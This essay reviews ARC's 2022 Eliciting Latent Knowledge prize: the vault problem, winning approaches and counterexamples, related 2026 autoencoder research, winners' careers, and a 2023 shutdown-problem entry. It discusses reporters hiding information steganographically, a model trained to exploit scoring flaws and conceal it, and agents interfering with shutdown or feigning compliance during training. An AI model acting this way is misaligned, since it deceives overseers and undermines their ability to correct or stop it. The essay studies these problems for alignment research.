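The AI Alignment Prize accepted work on any part of alignment. Three years after it closed, its funder, Paul Christiano, helped set a contest about a single problem. By then he had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem in December 2021, and ARC took entries until mid-February 2022.

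### The diamond in the vault

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other defences. Its developers have trained one part of the system, the predictor, to forecast what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. They then pick the actions whose forecast looks best. But a thief could take the diamond and put up a screen showing a picture of it. A good predictor might have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal state to forecast that picture correctly, and this hidden information is called latent knowledge.

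To extract the predictor's latent knowledge, the developers train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people can supply an answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, a direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The other, a human simulator, answers with what a person watching the cameras would believe.

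| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and put up a screen | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and both reporters give the right answer in them. In the last row, a person would label the human simulator's answer as correct, so more training data of the same kind could make things worse.

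The reporter that training produces may depend on which one is simpler or faster to compute. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), the contest rules from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed nine features of a possible world that would favour the wrong reporter. For instance, the predictor's model of the world might be so large, and so unlike a human's, that translating it takes an enormous amount of computation, while simulating a person who watches a video takes little. ARC did not know whether real systems would be like this, but it wanted a training method that would work even if they were.

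### What it took to win

The contest followed ARC's own research process. Someone proposes a training method, and someone else looks for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the method would produce a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers. An entry won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far, even if it didn't solve the problem.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that ARC received 197 entries and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. The rules had offered $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or required a new idea to break, but nobody won that much.

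ARC received more good entries than it expected, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than it had anticipated. The rules allowed for this, because a major purpose of the contest was to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute.

### Answers that help a second AI

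The most common winning idea was to reward a reporter for being useful to another AI system. ARC credited sixteen individuals or teams with versions of it, more than with all other approaches combined.

It grew out of a simpler idea, that training should perhaps reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes between a safe diamond and a well-hidden theft while a human simulator gives the same answer to both. But a reporter could get that reward by answering at random, using the predictor's state as the source of randomness. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so proposals of that kind earned at most an honorable mention.

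Random answers are varied but not informative, so the winners added an auxiliary model that uses the reporter's answers to do some task, and they rewarded the reporter when the answers helped. In the most common version, the auxiliary model had to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. If the reporter truthfully describes what is happening in the vault, the auxiliary model should be able to guess the activations better.

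The obvious weakness is steganography, or hiding a message inside an innocent-looking text. A reporter could pass information through its choice of words, or by making up answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty such questions, all unrelated, and the honest answer to each is "yes" nine times out of ten. Honest answers would carry only about 9 bits of information, while arbitrary answers could carry 20, enough to pick out one of about a million internal states, so arbitrary answers would earn more reward. ARC thought such channels were essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to entries vulnerable to this.

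Prize-winning entrants closed the channels for coded messages by stripping answers of everything except their meaning, asking questions with few possible answers, or checking that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC then needed a harder counterexample, in which the reporter describes a complete and consistent world that fits the camera footage and encodes information in its choice of world. For example, what is happening on the dark side of the moon has no bearing on the vault, so a reporter could say anything about it without contradicting itself. Leaving out irrelevant questions would fix that case, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves much open, including whether anyone has tampered. The entries won because this counterexample requires the reporter to compute such a code efficiently, which ARC was not sure it could do and regarded as a substantial extra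 assumption.

### Continuity and compression

Sam Marks proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) credited only him with that approach. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022) lists his $20,000 award, the largest of that round.

ARC illustrated the idea with a series of robberies in which the thief raises the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. Suppose the tenth attempt is the first fast enough to fit between two camera frames. The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost identical answers about them. A human simulator's answer switches from "the diamond is gone" for the first nine robberies to "the diamond is there" for the tenth. Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little.

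The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state isn't continuous in this sense. If it describes the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the activations but completely changes what they represent. The honest reporter's answers then have to jump suddenly, so the penalty falls on the reporter it was meant to favor. Forcing the predictor to use a smoother representation might not help, because a slight change in a ball's momentum can still change its position abruptly a few seconds later. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided the problem.

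Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately an entrant known only as "P", proposed compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. A compressor would keep enough information to answer a large set of questions but too little for another model to reconstruct the camera footage. This would make it harder for the reporter to predict what a person watching the footage would believe.

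ARC replied that the compressor could itself simulate a human. It could work out which worlds a human viewer would consider likely, group them by how the questions would be answered in each, and store an efficient code for one group. That code would be even shorter than an honest summary, because it leaves out everything that means nothing to a human. ARC was less confident in this reply. The crudest version would have to list every possible world, and ARC expected the best compressor in practice to translate directly in some places and imitate a human in others.

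Prizes also went to four other approaches, each with its own counterexample:

| Approach | Why it might work | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize a reporter for using many of the predictor's activations | Translation and simulation draw on different parts of the predictor | Sometimes fewer activations are enough to tell what a human will believe than to tell what is true |
| Use the reporter to make hypothetical changes inside the predictor, and have a human check the results | A human simulator's answers should stop making sense after the change | The reporter can treat the change itself as a coded description of the hypothetical case, and simulate a human's answers to it |
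| Train a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter needs only a small update at each step | The predictor may add a wholly new way of predicting, for which simulation is easier to learn than translation |
| Let the predictor pass work to an AI that reasons in human terms | An accurate description gets more useful help | The predictor can describe a fictional world containing a computer that runs whatever calculation it needs |

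A refutation normally counts as uptake on the five-grade scale, but these refutations shouldn't, because they were part of the judging and ARC had to find one for every winning approach.

### ARC's research after the contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was well placed to use the winning ideas because it had judged them all. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which it published in November 2022, describes its approach at the time. ARC planned to collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there, and to explain how the predictor's inner workings lead it to forecast a diamond in those cases. If that explanation doesn't account for a new forecast, the cause may be a fake diamond or a hacked camera.

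This post names no winning proposal, although it credits outsiders for related work on hidden triggers in neural networks and on testing explanations. ARC traces its approach of examining the reasons for a model's consistency to its own 2021 report, where it was already the top candidate. ARC had spent the year before the post moving almost entirely to that approach. Seeing so many alternatives fail may have encouraged the move, and that would be a benefit for a funder, but ARC does not give it as a reason.

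The November post has one small similarity to the continuity proposal. In the post, a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and in ARC's account of the proposal, a screen goes up between frames. The example is natural enough that ARC could easily have come up with it on its own.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* appeared the same month and discussed a kind of reasoning weaker than proof that could supply the explanations. ARC called the paper's subject an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. The paper is therefore related to the contest's question through an approach ARC had favoured before the contest opened.

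Jacob Hilton, who won money in the contest and later joined ARC, wrote the organization's 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. So at least one winner has helped explain and lead ARC's research. This is evidence of what the contest's entrants could do, but it doesn't show that later work built on Hilton's 2022 proposals.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved further from the contest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically by analysing its weights, without waiting to see it misbehave, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan, mostly "on the back burner", and nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. The post mentions neither the contest nor any winning proposal.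 Christiano confirms the change of emphasis in *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announces his return as executive director. He still thinks explanations could help to define better training goals, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently.

The 2026 plan resembles one of the winning approaches. ARC wants to watch a model during training and record new structure as it forms, so that the estimator learns whatever the model learns. The entrants who proposed a sequence of reporters also wanted to keep an honest helper up to date as the model grew. But ARC observed in 2022 that many machine-learning researchers already hoped honesty could survive a series of small updates, so the idea did not necessarily come from an entry.

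ARC's stated reason for watching the training process comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does, and no inspection of a finished model scrambled this way would work. ARC had raised the same possibility in 2022 as an objection to a group of entries that tried to recognize a human simulator by its resemblance to a model of human behaviour. Only ARC's objection lasted from that exchange, and the entries had earned honorable mentions at most.

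### The same idea in 2026

The idea of a reporter that helps another AI has reappeared outside ARC, in working systems. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models at the AI company Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, receives a single list of activations from inside a language model and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Both learn to make the error small:

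$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $z$ is the verbalizer's description, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. To make the error easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with that of someone who always guesses the average activations, $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

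This is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The systems scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after both models were initially trained on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after further training.

Anthropic's method closely matches the most common winning proposal. The language model under study is the predictor, the verbalizer is the reporter, and the reconstructor is the auxiliary model that has to guess the predictor's activations. But ARC's reporter answers questions, while the verbalizer writes whatever most helps the reconstructor. ARC also wanted a method that works in the worst case, whereas Anthropic wanted a practical tool for checking its models.

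In one test, AI agents had to work out why a model behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in how AI answers are scored, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and they describe it as "eliciting the latent knowledge" of the model.

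They also tested for steganography, the danger ARC had raised in 2022. If the verbalizer's wording contained a hidden code, rewording the description should ruin the reconstruction. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly. However, some early runs without the practice stage had produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved, and the researchers think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code. One safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the verbalizer's initial writing style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that this discourages descriptions that the reconstructor can exploit but a human reader can't understand. Several of the 2022 winners had also tried to limit the information an answer could carry beyond its meaning.

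ARC's harder counterexample, false content that is still useful, has turned out to be a practical problem. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), researchers gave one system deliberately false descriptions to practise on. After full training it scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal system, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even the normal system's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

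One possible explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern that the reconstructor can decode, which would be close to what ARC imagined. Another is that nearly every description quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that this was enough for the reconstructor. The researchers have some evidence for the second explanation, since a system trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached 0.67. They used a small, older model. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 did better, but while 64% of its claims about a text's theme were judged plausible, only 24% of its claims about details were.

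Other results suggest that any private code is at most partial. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, with a loss equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from the main training. The reconstructor could not have used descriptions written in a purely private code.

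Researchers now test directly for latent knowledge, though in a milder sense than ARC's. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether these autoencoders can extract things that a model can't or won't state when asked. One test uses English essays by people with nine different native languages and checks whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal the writer's native language. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly, using 32 wordings of the question. They can mark the answers because they know who wrote each essay, whereas ARC's vault problem is hard because nobody knows the answer.

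### Descent or convergence

If this work came from the contest, it would be the strongest follow-up to any 2022 proposal, because it builds, tests and criticizes the central idea. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not mention ARC, the contest or any winning entry where they discuss related work or acknowledge their influences. They do credit the Consistency Lens, a similar system that Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed in 2023, and describe it as independent. Kantamneni, one of the lead authors, also credited it in a forum comment. Roger advised the project in its early stages.

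Meanwhile, Slava Chalnev had built nearly the same thing alone. *Cycle-consistent activation oracles* takes its principle from translation, where a text translated into another language and back should end up roughly where it started. His system could pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but it was poor at reporting what the activation contained. Given a simple sum, it mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10 or 12 whatever the answer was, although for medium-difficulty problems a simpler tool could read the answer's first digit from the same place every time. Chalnev concluded that the training rewards text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state, whether or not the text describes the activation. ARC had pointed out much the same gap between useful and honest, and Chalnev does not mention the contest either.

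The contest could have influenced Anthropic's paper. Its last-named author, Samuel Marks, appears to be the Sam Marks who won with the continuity proposal. He would have had good reason to read ARC's results, which describe the idea of guessing the predictor's activations in some detail. Greenblatt has also had contact with ARC, having commented on a draft of its 2024 overview. These connections make it plausible that someone involved had met the idea in ARC's version, but they don't show that anyone needed ARC's version to arrive at it.

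Independent discovery looks more likely. More than a dozen entrants reached versions of this idea within a few weeks in 2022, and at least two later groups reached it again, as far as they report, without relying on one another, so it doesn't need a single source. The idea also has a standard precursor in machine learning, the autoencoder, which compresses data and then learns to reconstruct them. By 2026, language models had become good enough to write the descriptions. Because a match in content alone earns no grade, this line of work remains an ungraded lead. A draft, an email or a recollection from one of the people involved could change that.

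Even then it would be hard to say whose answer had been used. Entrants shared their proposals with ARC in documents, and ARC decided not to post them all but encouraged people to post their own. ARC's results post covers about 90% of the submissions, but in summaries that merge many proposals into one approach. Anyone who learned the idea there would naturally cite ARC, so pingbacks and citations would lead only to ARC's post. To divide the credit among the sixteen individuals and teams, someone would have to find their original documents and compare them, including the exact safeguards each proposed against hidden codes. If an author never posted an entry, only ARC and that author may still have the text.

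## The later careers of the people who won the 2022 prize

Little evidence connects the 2022 proposals to later research, but the people who wrote them may still have gone on to do useful work. When the contest opened, Holden Karnofsky, then on ARC's board, wrote that it existed mostly to find researchers ARC might hire. ARC had only two researchers at the time, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. Karnofsky added that ARC worried good candidates would rule themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

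The contest followed the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own research process, so it was a sample of the job. ARC was also recruiting in the usual way, with an interview and a day at its office. In early 2022 it advertised for one or two more researchers in *ARC is hiring!* and encouraged anyone who liked proposing training methods and counterexamples to apply, even without research experience.

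### The list of winners

The obvious starting point is the results post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which lists 32 people with prize-winning approaches, one of them only as "P". ARC also gave 32 prizes, but the numbers match by coincidence. Some people on the list shared an entry, and Karnofsky is on it although board members could not receive money. Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel are not on it, although both won money in the first round.

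The distinction between winners and other entrants was also unclear. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

The table covers four people on the list.

| Person | Around the time of the contest | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Hilton | Researcher at OpenAI | Vice-president of research at ARC (2026) |
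| Beth Barnes | Worked at OpenAI, then ran ARC's evaluations project by the end of 2022 | Head of research at METR, which tests what AI models can do (2024) |
| Holden Karnofsky | Member of ARC's board | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) |
| Sam Marks | Doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard | Head of a safety research team at Anthropic |

Three of the four winners in the table were insiders, and Marks looks like a newcomer. The table leaves out the other 28 people, whether or not they stayed in the field, so it cannot show what share of the winners did. "P" is the only winner nobody could trace without inside knowledge.

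The three insiders all had a connection to OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists the 2024 positions of Barnes and Karnofsky. It is a forum post about which former staff and board members had signed agreements not to criticize the company. Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC. He had probably come across some of these people, or at least their work, long before he read their entries.

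### What ARC got for its money

The permanent theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) grew by one person in the year and a half after the contest opened. In June 2023, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* listed two permanent members besides Christiano: Xu, who had been there all along, and Hilton. ARC now lists five full-time researchers: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Only Hilton is on the 2022 prize list.

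Barnes also worked at ARC, where her evaluations project tested whether language models could gain power, for instance by earning money and renting servers to run more copies of themselves. The project later became METR, as Barnes (2023) noted in *METR is hiring!* ARC had credited her and Nate Thomas for proposing a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Her evaluations work has been influential, but it does not obviously build on that winning entry.

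If Hilton was the contest's one lasting hire for the theory team, ARC spent $274,000 in prizes to find him. ARC advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year, so the prizes cost about as much as one researcher's salary for 8 to 22 months. Even at an hour each, judging the 197 entries would also have taken one person about five working weeks, a lot for an organization with two researchers.

The prize also did little to narrow the pool of candidates, so an employer with one or two vacancies would still have had to interview people. In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid seven of them. Its announcement gives the total as eight winners but lists only seven names.

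By 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed how it recruited. Applicants took a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, spoke to ARC by phone and then spent a day at the office. ARC also invited people to visit for one to three months, and expected to offer full-time jobs to about half of them. Visits have since become its main way of recruiting. ARC offers them all year round, typically for ten weeks, and most of its team members started as visitors.

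ARC probably learns more about a candidate from a long visit than from a contest entry, because a visit shows how someone works with colleagues and responds to setbacks. ARC was already moving away from the kind of work the contest had tested for. Its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, so it wanted people with a stronger theoretical background than before.

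ARC still considered prizes useful for some problems. In the 2023 advertisement, it described a set of problems about filling in the missing entries of matrices as better suited to prizes because they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well posed. A judge can check answers to such problems without much argument, whereas the 2022 contest required many judgement calls.

### Jacob Hilton

Hilton won $10,000 in the first round for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. According to his profile, *Jacob Hilton*, on the website of the mentoring programme MATS, he has a PhD in set theory from the University of Leeds. The profile also lists his earlier research at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, how performance changes with scale, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

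Hilton was already familiar with alignment. His forum profile, *Jacob_Hilton*, includes a post on algorithmic probability from April 2017, almost five years before the contest. On January 17, 2022, three days after the first-round cut-off, he published "Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI". He was evidently already thinking about how to make AI systems honest, a topic close to the contest's subject.

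The contest may still have helped bring him to ARC, but it took a while. He wrote about OpenAI in August 2022 and about flaws in reward models that October. His first ARC post, the hiring advertisement he wrote with Christiano and Xu, came in June 2023, sixteen months after the contest closed.

The contest could have mattered by showing ARC that Hilton was good at its kind of research, or by showing Hilton that he enjoyed it. The second seems more likely, since ARC could have learned about his ability from his published work and former colleagues. He might also have joined without the contest, because ARC was hiring and he had the right background.

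Hilton later became ARC's executive director. Christiano returned to that position in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research, though his MATS profile still lists him as executive director.

His later work does not appear to use his winning idea, which was to penalize a reporter for relying on too many parts of the predictor. His posts for ARC have been about explaining the behaviour of neural networks and about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change what a model does. The penalty and ARC's explanations are loosely similar, since both concern the internal causes of an output. But ARC had already discussed a related penalty in its 2021 report, for reporters that rely on the later stages of the predictor's computation, so any such idea in ARC's later research could have come from that report.

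### Sam Marks

The contest more plausibly changed Marks's career. According to his own page, *Samuel Marks*, he received his PhD from Harvard in May 2023 for work on p-adic Hodge theory, a branch of pure mathematics with no obvious connection to AI. He was still a student when he won $20,000 for proposing that reporters should be continuous.

In April 2022, after the contest, Marks published an essay arguing that anyone very optimistic about eliciting latent knowledge should also be optimistic about a much more ambitious plan. If people could get honest answers to any question, they could extract a model's understanding of human values and train another AI to pursue them. Marks thought this scenario was far-fetched. He found it more plausible that honest answers to narrow questions, such as whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, could keep people safe for a while.

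Sam Marks joined MATS in the summer of 2022. MATS describes that year's cohort as its first full-scale programme, with 31 fellows and seven mentors from organizations including ARC and OpenAI (*Sam Marks*). The fellows spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley. After his doctorate, Marks became a postdoctoral researcher in interpretability under David Bau at Northeastern University. He now leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team.

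The order of events is consistent with the contest having led him into alignment research. A large prize could have made a career change seem realistic, and it would have helped his application to MATS. But he was already curious about alignment when he entered the contest, and MATS was about to start taking people like him anyway. His Harvard doctorate in mathematics would also have interested many AI employers, which gave him an option most newcomers lack.

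Marks's research is still close to the contest's question. His team tries to judge AI systems by whether their internal reasoning is suspicious, as well as by their behavior. MATS's *Samuel Marks* gives the example of detecting lies, including lies that are hard to recognize from a model's inputs and outputs alone. The contest rules had pushed entrants in a similar direction. The Alignment Research Center suspected that better training data would not be enough, and that a solution would have to "open up the black box" and depend on a model's internal structure.

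The resemblance is strongest in "Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers", an April 2024 post on Sam Marks's forum profile. It is about how to tell two systems apart by looking inside them when they give the same answers on the available data for different reasons, one of which the developers did not intend. ARC's direct translator and human simulator pose the same difficulty, because they agree on every case that people can label.

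*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), with Marks as last author, is about how to discover knowledge that a model has but does not state. The researchers trained three families of language models to have specific knowledge and use it in later tasks. Because they know what each model is hiding, they can check their methods' answers, which nobody could do in ARC's vault problem.

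None of this builds on the continuity proposal. To do that, a later method would have to penalize abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Marks did stay interested in the problem, which a funder would count as a success if it wanted more people working on the problem, but not if it was paying for the answer.

Neither Hilton's nor Marks's professional biography mentions the contest. This is weak evidence about its importance, because short biographies rarely mention old prizes, but it means neither has made a statement like Kosoy's about her essay. The most useful addition from either would be an account of what he had planned to do in the spring of 2022 before he entered.

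### Participants' own accounts

The most detailed account of the contest's effect on a career comes from a participant who is not on the list of winners. In a later review of ARC's report, the participant described it as one of their first introductions to AI safety. They had recently moved to Berkeley to learn about the subject. The reviewer appears to be Akash Wasil. If so, the contest helped to train an organizer of another contest, the AI Alignment Awards, which Wasil announced about four months after offering $500 for alignment contest ideas in mid-2022.

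The review describes a small subculture around the problem. In January and February 2022, people in Berkeley discussed their proposals over lunch and dinner, and some went on weekend retreats about it. Many junior researchers used the problem to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than 500.

One winner, Tamera, was a friend of the reviewer, who invited her to Berkeley to work on the problem together. She met alignment researchers during the visit and later moved there. By the time of the review she was a research resident at Anthropic, and the reviewer's best guess was that the visit had sped up her career considerably. According to Forethought's *Tamera Lanham*, she went on to work on Anthropic's alignment team, where she studied whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach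 their answers, and then became a visiting scholar at Forethought. Her degree was in biochemistry.

Lanham is not on ARC's list either, so a study of winners would miss what may be one of the contest's clearest effects on a career. But the evidence is one friend's guess, and the invitation probably mattered at least as much as the prize money. The reviewer also pointed out that several efforts to build the alignment community were growing at the same time, and worried that fewer newcomers may have developed their own ideas because so many were working on one problem.

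Karnofsky's experience suggests that the contest really was open to people without technical training. He had never written machine-learning code or worked through a textbook on the subject, yet his proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on them, which would have come to $500 to $750 an hour, compared with $17 to $31 for Turner's third-round entries in the AI Alignment Prize. But Karnofsky had an unusual advantage, because he had reviewed a draft of ARC's report and had already asked its authors many basic questions.

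A typical entrant earned much less, but the pay was still reasonable. ARC paid an average of about $1,390 per entry, including those that won nothing. If each entry took as long as Karnofsky's work, entrants earned about $46 to $70 an hour on average. A newcomer could therefore try alignment research for a few weeks without necessarily losing much money, although payment wasn't guaranteed.

When the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest, it also gave retroactive prizes totaling $11,000 to David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Yonadav Shavit for existing proposals. In a comment on the first-round results, one of the four estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize money.

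The quarter comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could form. If the prizewinner comes first, they have half the chance of producing the idea alone, and Viteri's comment adds the other half. If Viteri comes first, the comment produces nothing by itself and the prizewinner adds everything. Viteri's share is therefore

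$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + 0\right) = \frac{1}{4}.$$

The estimate of one half is a guess, but few prizewinners try to measure how much they owe to others. It also shows that a person can help produce a winning idea without being listed with it in the results.

### Why successful careers are easy to overcount

Winners who did well are easier to find. Hilton and Marks have profile pages because employers and training programmes advertise successful people. Someone who spent six months on alignment and returned to software engineering may have no page that mentions it. Common names on ARC's list, such as Kevin Wang and Bryan Chen, also make the search harder. Even if only 8 of the 32 people had prominent careers in AI safety, a quick search could easily turn up four of those eight first and give the impression that every winner had succeeded.

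The field also grew quickly after 2022. MATS ran its first full-scale programme a few months after the contest, ARC's research staff went from two to five, and METR was recruiting for four kinds of position at the end of 2023. Anyone with mathematical ability and an interest in alignment had a better chance of finding work in 2024 than in 2021, with or without a prize. If 40% of serious entrants who won nothing had alignment jobs by 2026, then about 13 of the 32 winners should have them too, even if winning made no difference. (The 40% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.)

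Selection adds to the problem because people able to win were already likely to do well. Hilton had a job at a leading AI company, and Marks was finishing a doctorate at Harvard. The judges' changing standards also make it hard to compare winners with people who just missed a prize.

A list of winners also creates errors in the opposite direction, because it leaves out people like Lanham, and people who never entered aren't on any list. One machine-learning engineer with about seven years of experience read the material for two hours and came up with two strategies and no counterexamples to them, but decided not to submit either for fear of wasting ARC's time.

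## Elliott Thornley's 2023 entry on the shutdown problem

In late 2022 the AI Alignment Awards opened two contests, each on a known alignment problem. One was on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was on the shutdown problem, the difficulty of building a useful AI agent that lets people switch it off. The organizers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. They welcomed people with no experience in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a $75,000 grant for the shutdown contest.

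The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave out seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. The largest went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, for an entry on the shutdown problem. Nate Soares, lead author on the 2015 paper that set out the problem, judged the entry. He liked how Thornley broke the problem into separate assumptions and asked which an agent could do without. He wanted the entry to be much more distilled and to go further into what happens when an agent breaks the standard axioms of rational choice.

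### Why a useful agent cares when it is switched off

Thornley's version of the problem requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A machine that does nothing meets the first two conditions. But an agent that is good at pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stay on. In Stuart Russell's example, it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched it off. An agent that would rather be off is also a problem, since it might misbehave to get people to press the button.

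In *The Shutdown Problem*, a long post from February 2024, Thornley gives a simple theorem that makes the difficulty precise. The theorem is about trajectories, the possible lives of an agent from start to shutdown. An agent prefers one trajectory to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone offered two envelopes with three dollars in each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either envelope would make them prefer it. Someone torn between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown would probably still be torn if the accountant's salary went up by a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. An agent with no preferential gaps has complete preferences.

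Now take an agent whose job is to make money, and suppose its preferences are complete. Call a long trajectory in which it makes $1 $\ell_1$, and an equally long one in which it makes $2 $\ell_2$. A useful agent has to prefer $\ell_2$. Let $s$ be any shorter trajectory, in which someone presses the button earlier. If the agent lacks a preference between $s$ and $\ell_1$, it must be indifferent, so the extra dollar settles the matter and it prefers $\ell_2$ to $s$. If it lacks a preference between $s$ and $\ell_2$, taking a dollar away settles the matter and it prefers $s$ to $\ell_1$. In symbols, with $\succ$ for preference and $\sim$ for indifference:

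$$\ell_2 \succ \ell_1 \ \text{and}\ s \sim \ell_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \ell_2 \succ s$$

$$\ell_2 \succ \ell_1 \ \text{and}\ s \sim \ell_2 \;\Rightarrow\; s \succ \ell_1$$

So the agent must have a preference between the short trajectory $s$ and at least one of the long ones. A more useful agent would also prefer making $3 to $2, and $4 to $3, and it can lack a preference between $s$ and at most one trajectory on that list. The more it cares about doing its job well, the more often it will care when people switch it off, and the more reasons it will have to interfere with the button.

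Thornley notes that John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who advised the contest's organizers, made a similar point in a separate post. If Wentworth reached it independently, a later paper that connects shutdown with incomplete preferences could have drawn the idea from either of them.

### Dropping completeness

The proof fails if the agent can have preferential gaps, so Thornley proposes to build agents that have many of them. He wants these agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST reliably chooses $2 over $1 when shutdown comes at the same time either way. It has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however much money it would get in each.

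Real agents rarely choose between certain outcomes, so Thornley adds a principle for gambles called Timestep Dominance. An agent that follows it never picks an option that is worse than another for some shutdown times and better for none. In his example, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone or spend resources on blocking it. The payoffs below come from his example, but the probabilities are invented.

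| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Total utility if shutdown is early | Total utility if shutdown is late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block the button | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected utility blocks the button, because it will then probably run long enough to earn more. But whichever of the two times it shuts down, the agent is one unit worse off for having blocked the button. An agent that follows Timestep Dominance therefore doesn't block it. This works only if interference always leaves the agent worse off in this way, and Thornley argues that people can make sure it does.

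Training an agent never to interfere with the shutdown button would be simpler. Thornley thinks developers should try that, but he doesn't trust it as the only safeguard. Trainers may miss subtle interference and reward it by accident. The agent may learn to avoid only the methods it was punished for, or it may pretend to have learned not to interfere until training ends. By contrast, trainers can easily observe whether the agent chose a long or a short trajectory, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately.

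### How the idea changed after the contest

Thornley has reworked the entry several times, alone and with others. All of these versions are self-uptake, but some draw more directly on the winning text than others.

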